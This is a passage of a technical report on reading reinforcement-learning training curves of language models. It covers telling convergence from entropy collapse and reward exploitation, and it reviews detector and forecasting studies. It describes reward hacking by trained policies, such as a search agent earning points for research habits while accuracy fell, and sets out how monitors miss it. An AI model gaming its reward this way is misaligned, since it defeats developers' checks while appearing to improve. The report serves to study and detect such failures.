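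That figure assumes an independent checker. If the training checker graded the held-out problems, the chance of a fall under exploitation might be only 0.10, because the exploit would usually work there too. The probability of exploitation after the second piece of evidence would then be 11%, close to its starting value.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If a training recipe is known for early hacking, a developer might start with 45% for convergence, 15% for collapse and 40% for exploitation. The same fall in entropy and in the independently graded score would then raise the probability of exploitation to 87%.

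If closing the loophole had not lowered the reward, the probability of exploitation would have fallen from 54% to 19%. It would not have fallen to zero, because the policy could have been using a loophole that nobody suspected.

The calculation also assumes the pieces of evidence are independent once the state is known. Three held-out scores from one flawed checker would break this assumption, and multiplying them together would produce far too much confidence.

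### Which check to use for each signal

Most dashboard readings are compatible with at least two states. The last column gives the check most likely to separate them.

| Signal | States it could indicate | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls while reward rises | Convergence, collapse or exploitation | Grade held-out answers with an independent checker, then compare pass@k with the starting model |
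| Reward rises while the held-out score falls | Exploitation, or overfitting | Grade the training answers with an independent checker |
| Reward is flat and reward spread is low | Convergence, collapse or a settled exploit | Look at the average reward, grade answers independently, then try harder or easier problems |
| Entropy is steady while reward stalls | Collapse, or unsuitable problems | Match reasoning to its prompt, then try easier problems |
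| KL divergence from the starting model rises | Convergence, collapse or exploitation | Rule out software error, then inspect which answers became more common |
| Effective rank falls | Convergence or collapse | Train the policy and its starting model on a fresh task |
| Answers suddenly get longer | Convergence, collapse or exploitation | Measure repetition and cut-off answers, then sort answers by advantage |
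| Reasoning mentions shortcuts less often | Convergence, or hidden exploitation | Count exploits in the answers themselves |

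## How often the signals are misread

A signal is misread when someone infers one state from it and later evidence establishes another. For example, a developer might see entropy fall and reward rise, conclude that the policy has converged, and then find that an independent checker rejects most of its answers. A developer might also stop a run that seems to have collapsed but would have recovered.

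Measuring how often people misread the signals would require a sample of runs, a judgement about each run recorded before its outcome was known, and later evidence that doesn't come from the same signal. It would also require separate figures for the miss rate, which is the share of bad runs that people judge healthy, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy runs that people judge bad. Overall accuracy can hide both. If 90% of runs are healthy, someone who always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time but misses every bad run.

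Nobody seems to have published either rate for people reading language-model training curves. The available studies cover related tasks, such as debugging code or detecting planted faults.

### How well people and programs diagnose training runs

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) reports the one experiment with human participants. Fifteen people with a median of two years' experience had 15 minutes to diagnose five planted faults in a small reinforcement learning program. Although the researchers had marked where the faults were, participants diagnosed 0.87 faults on average, and six diagnosed none. This suggests that diagnosis is hard, but it isn't a misreading rate, because participants worked on code more than on curves. They also knew that the program had faults, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people raise false alarms about healthy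 programs.

Automatic detectors can look much better than they are if they are tested on familiar programs. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, collected 5,542 training runs of 38 ordinary deep learning programs with planted faults. A simple classifier predicted one of four fault types from a run's first five passes through the data. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type) was 46.9% when it was trained on other runs of the same program. On unfamiliar programs it was 27.9%, hardly above the 25% expected from guessing. The classifier had partly learned to recognise programs instead of faults. People who are good at reading their own team's runs may also do worse on a new project.

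In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how often the signals are misread in reinforcement learning of language models. They planted 16 types of fault, including reward hacking and entropy collapse, while training models on arithmetic problems. Their detector compares reward, KL divergence, entropy and other signals with those of healthy runs.

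| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs in the benchmark | 320 | 448 |
| Share of faulty runs flagged | 78.75% | 58.71% |
| Share of flagged runs that were faulty | 99.60% | 99.62% |
| Score for naming the fault type | 85.51% | 42.16% |

The detector missed about a fifth of the obvious faults and two fifths of the subtle ones. The third row is almost perfect only because the benchmark has 768 faulty runs and 11 healthy ones. The percentages imply about one false alarm in each column, or 9% of the healthy runs, but with only 11 of those the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 41%.

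Even a 9% false alarm rate would matter in practice. If 100 of a team's 1,000 runs had obvious faults, the detector would flag 79 of them and 82 of the 900 healthy runs, so about half of its alarms would be false. The miss rates are probably underestimates as well, because Zhang and colleagues kept a faulty run only if its signals matched the pattern they expected from that fault.

Their work does support Verma's advice to compare a run with similar ones. Without the comparison with healthy runs, the detector caught only 12% of the obvious faults.

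### AI models as readers of training curves

AI agents now run many training experiments themselves, so their judgement matters too. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 language models could predict the rest of a training curve from its first 20% and the run's settings, description and code. The benchmark has 682 real runs, 150 of them from reinforcement learning. Forecasts are given a skill score, where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect.

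The best language model scored 0.43 at forecasting reward curves, compared with 0.13 for the best method that only extrapolates the curve. However, no forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail. Even an accurate reward forecast wouldn't be enough to detect exploitation, since an exploiting policy can have an excellent reward curve.

Agents also make cruder mistakes. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes an agent that stopped a training run after three passes through the data because it had "plateaued". The agent then switched to a method that did worse at first, and let that one continue. In four other cases, an agent mistook total processor time for elapsed time and stopped training because it believed a script had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. These are misjudgements, but nobody resumed the "plateaued"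 run to find out whether it would have improved.

### Reward statistics as alarms

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three common statistics could reveal reward hacking: the mean reward, its standard deviation and a KL divergence. They trained an image generator using four reward models (ICT, CLIP, HPS and HP), and human experts judged that it began to exploit HPS at step 200. The researchers then checked the three statistics for signs of this, using 50 images for the same prompt at each checkpoint.

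The mean and standard deviation showed no clear change at step 200. The mean HPS score even fell slowly, from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, so a developer waiting for the exploited reward to shoot up would have seen nothing. KL divergence did react:

| Reward model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
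| HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

(There is one value per reward model, so this KL appears to compare distributions of scores. It isn't the usual KL between the policy and its starting model.)

The KL spiked for all four reward models at once, so it couldn't show which one the generator was exploiting. The HPS value was lower at step 300 than at step 100, although the exploitation had already begun, so a developer who looked only at those two steps would have missed it.

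Averages over prompts are not much more reliable. At step 300, the mean CLIP score was 0.14 for one prompt and 0.30 for another. That difference is larger than the change on the first test prompt over 400 steps of training, so the effect of a new batch of prompts could be mistaken for a change in the model.

The test follows one prompt and has no healthy run for comparison, so it can't give a false-alarm rate. Ba and colleagues eventually used a model that evaluates the images directly. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples, which is encouraging, but this result measures how well a model can judge outputs, not training curves.

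### An entropy threshold for stopping runs

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) found that this practice selected the worst checkpoint for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. More fine-tuning raised pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 during later reinforcement learning fell from 80.6% to 48.1%.

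They therefore suggest two rules. A checkpoint is high-risk if its entropy is below 0.18 nats before reinforcement learning starts. A run is in trouble if entropy falls by more than 50% between steps 10 and 150. The table applies both rules to one run per checkpoint. The last column averages three runs.

| Passes through the fine-tuning data | Entropy before (nats) | Below 0.18? | Drop by step 150 | Above 50%? | Best pass@10 |
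|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | No | 24% | No | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | Yes | 44% | No | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | Yes | 56% | Yes | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | No | 28% | No | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | Yes | 64% | Yes | 48.1% |

Both rules flag the worst of the five checkpoints and miss the second-worst. The paper gives no false-alarm or miss rate. If those two checkpoints count as failures, each rule misses one of two failures, and the first rule raises two false alarms among the other three checkpoints while the second raises one. Five checkpoints are far too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers chose the thresholds using the same Qwen experiments, which gave the rules an advantage.

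The 1.9-pass checkpoint had the best pass@10 in a larger test after training, 64.3%, and the researchers recommend it. But the first rule, as Aphale and Liu state it in their conference slides, is to reject any checkpoint below 0.18 nats, which would rule this one out.

Across all 15 Qwen runs (five checkpoints with three random seeds each), entropy had a rank correlation of +0.69 with the best pass@10. Pass@1 before reinforcement learning had a correlation of −0.75, so a low pass@1 predicted a high best pass@10 slightly better than high entropy did. Both entropy and pass@1 changed with the amount of fine-tuning, so it is hard to say whether low entropy caused the poor results.

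A second model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, provided a partial check. At all four checkpoints, average entropy was above the threshold of 0.18 nats and average pass@10 improved, as the rule predicts. But at the most heavily trained checkpoint, average entropy was only 0.185 nats, and the reported spread implies that at least one of the three runs started below 0.18. If pass@10 also improved in that run, the rule would have produced a false alarm.

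Entropy was also seriously misleading in one case. Aphale and Liu raised the entropy of the worst Qwen checkpoint with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on every token. Entropy rose above that of every other checkpoint, but the best pass@10 fell to 21.4%, the lowest in the study. The added entropy came from probability spread over irrelevant tokens.

Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on the test. The least fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint reached a pass@10 of 80.6% during training, but fell from 66.3% to 59.7% on the larger test run before and after training. All five Qwen checkpoints got worse on the larger test, so by a strict standard every run failed, including the ones that neither rule flagged.

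### A search agent that was getting worse

Verma gives the clearest account of a team misreading its own run. In that run, a Wikipedia search agent earned reward for overlap between its answer and the correct one, and for basing the answer on retrieved text. It lost reward for too many searches, repeated searches and invalid commands. These parts were added together, so the agent could earn points for good research habits even when its answer was wrong.

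At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, while the training score had risen to about 0.50. At step 1,302 the answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. The team blamed the collapse on the limit cutting answers short and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

So the team misread the run twice. It first took a rising training score for progress, and then took a symptom for the cause. (The book is inconsistent about step 1,302. The text says that reward was still rising, but the accompanying table says that the training score collapsed. Either way, accuracy had dropped at least 300 steps earlier.)

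Verma then changed the reward so that credit for the research habits depended on how correct the answer was. The software multiplied that credit by F/(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the overlap score, from 0 to 1. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. This is better evidence about the cause than the failed fix, but it isn't conclusive, because another run survived without this change, although it performed worse.

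### When the correction is also uncertain

A held-out score can be misleading too, especially when the test is small. Verma found that the ranking of models changed when the test grew from 36 questions to 500, as would be expected by chance. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 52.5% and another's is 47.5%, and their errors are independent. The worse model would score higher in about 29% of 36-question tests, but in only about 5% of 500-question tests.

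Even when a score really improves, the model may not have learned from its reward. *Spurious Rewards* showed this in experiments with random rewards, as did Mao and colleagues. Researchers therefore need a comparison run with an uninformative reward before they credit a reward with an improvement.

A weak baseline can also make a rising score misleading. If the original model loses points for wrongly formatted answers, training can raise its score without improving its reasoning. In the comparison by Prabhudesai and colleagues, rewarding correct formatting alone produced more than a quarter of the entropy reward's gain on AIME. Verma saw a larger effect after letting the search agent take up to four turns per question. Accuracy on questions that needed several searches rose by about 15 points, and Verma concluded that the model could already answer them but had been running out of turns.

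### Do dashboards give 30 to 100 steps of warning?

Verma claims that most failed runs give 30 to 100 steps of warning, and suggests that developers intervene when entropy stays below 0.10 nats for about ten steps or when KL divergence from the starting model exceeds about 0.5. Verma calls these limits starting points and tells readers to measure their own.

The entropy limit would have caught Verma's first search run, in which learning stalled. It would also have stopped successful runs, such as the one in which GRPO more than doubled the accuracy of Jin and colleagues' model although entropy ended at 0.02 nats. Because the limit is a minimum, it can't catch runs in which entropy explodes, as it did in Verma's next two attempts.

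Verma's rule sets a KL limit of 0.5 nats but doesn't specify whether that is per token or per answer, which makes a large difference. The last reading in the log at the start of this report was far below the limit per token but about ten times the limit per answer.

The claim about early warning is still plausible for sudden breakdowns. It doesn't contradict the weak correlation between entropy and success in *RAGEN-2*, or Gulcehre and colleagues' finding that the link between rank and performance disappeared when they varied more settings, because those studies compared different runs, while Verma looks for sudden changes within one run. The poor forecasts in Zhao and colleagues' study challenge the claim more directly, but the forecasters saw only the first fifth of each run. A warning 50 steps before a late failure would usually come after that point.

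The larger problem is that the claim describes only failed runs. A developer who sees a warning needs to know how many healthy runs show the same sign, and Verma gives no counts for failed or healthy runs. Slow exploitation is a separate problem, because accuracy in the search agent fell at least 300 steps before the collapse, so a warning 100 steps before the collapse would have come too late.

### Why published runs can't supply the rate

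Counting misreadings in published papers wouldn't show how common they are, because researchers choose which runs to publish. Verma describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. Suppose entropy falls in 80 runs, of which 40 succeed and 40 fail. If researchers publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers see 36 successes and 4 failures. Runs with falling entropy then seem to succeed 90% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

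The bias can also go in the opposite direction and make falling entropy look more dangerous than it is. A paper that introduces a cure for entropy collapse needs to show a run that collapsed, and a book about failures will mostly contain examples of failure.

False alarms are especially likely to go unrecorded. When a developer stops a run because of a warning, nobody finds out whether the run would have recovered. The developer may count it as a failure that the dashboard detected in time.

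### A study that could measure it

A useful study would have to include runs before anyone knew how they would turn out. It could work like this:

1. Register every run when it starts, and keep the ones that crash or that someone abandons.
2. At fixed steps, show the curves to developers, automatic detectors and AI agents. Ask each for the probability of convergence, collapse and exploitation.
3. Continue a random share of the runs that they would have stopped, so that false alarms become visible.
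4. Establish each policy's state with independent checkers, pass@k and further training. The people who do this shouldn't see the earlier judgements.
5. Report misses and false alarms separately for each state, and test detectors on projects they haven't seen.

If the true miss rate is 20%, the study would need about 246 bad runs to measure it to within 5 percentage points. If one run in five involves exploitation, measuring the miss rate for exploitation alone would take about 1,230 runs. The real number would be higher because runs from the same team tend to resemble one another.

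Collections of this size already exist. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 attempts by AI agents to train small language models, each with up to ten hours on one GPU. The logs record the agents' commands, training jobs and evaluation results, so researchers could look for the judgements behind each decision, but they would still have to establish what state each model was in.

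Collecting explicit judgements from the start would be easier. *FARL* (2026), an automated system for designing reinforcement learning experiments, already does something similar. When a run goes wrong, it proposes an explanation, predicts what a particular change should improve, and tests that prediction. If training software kept such records for every run, including the healthy ones, researchers could count how often the diagnoses were wrong.
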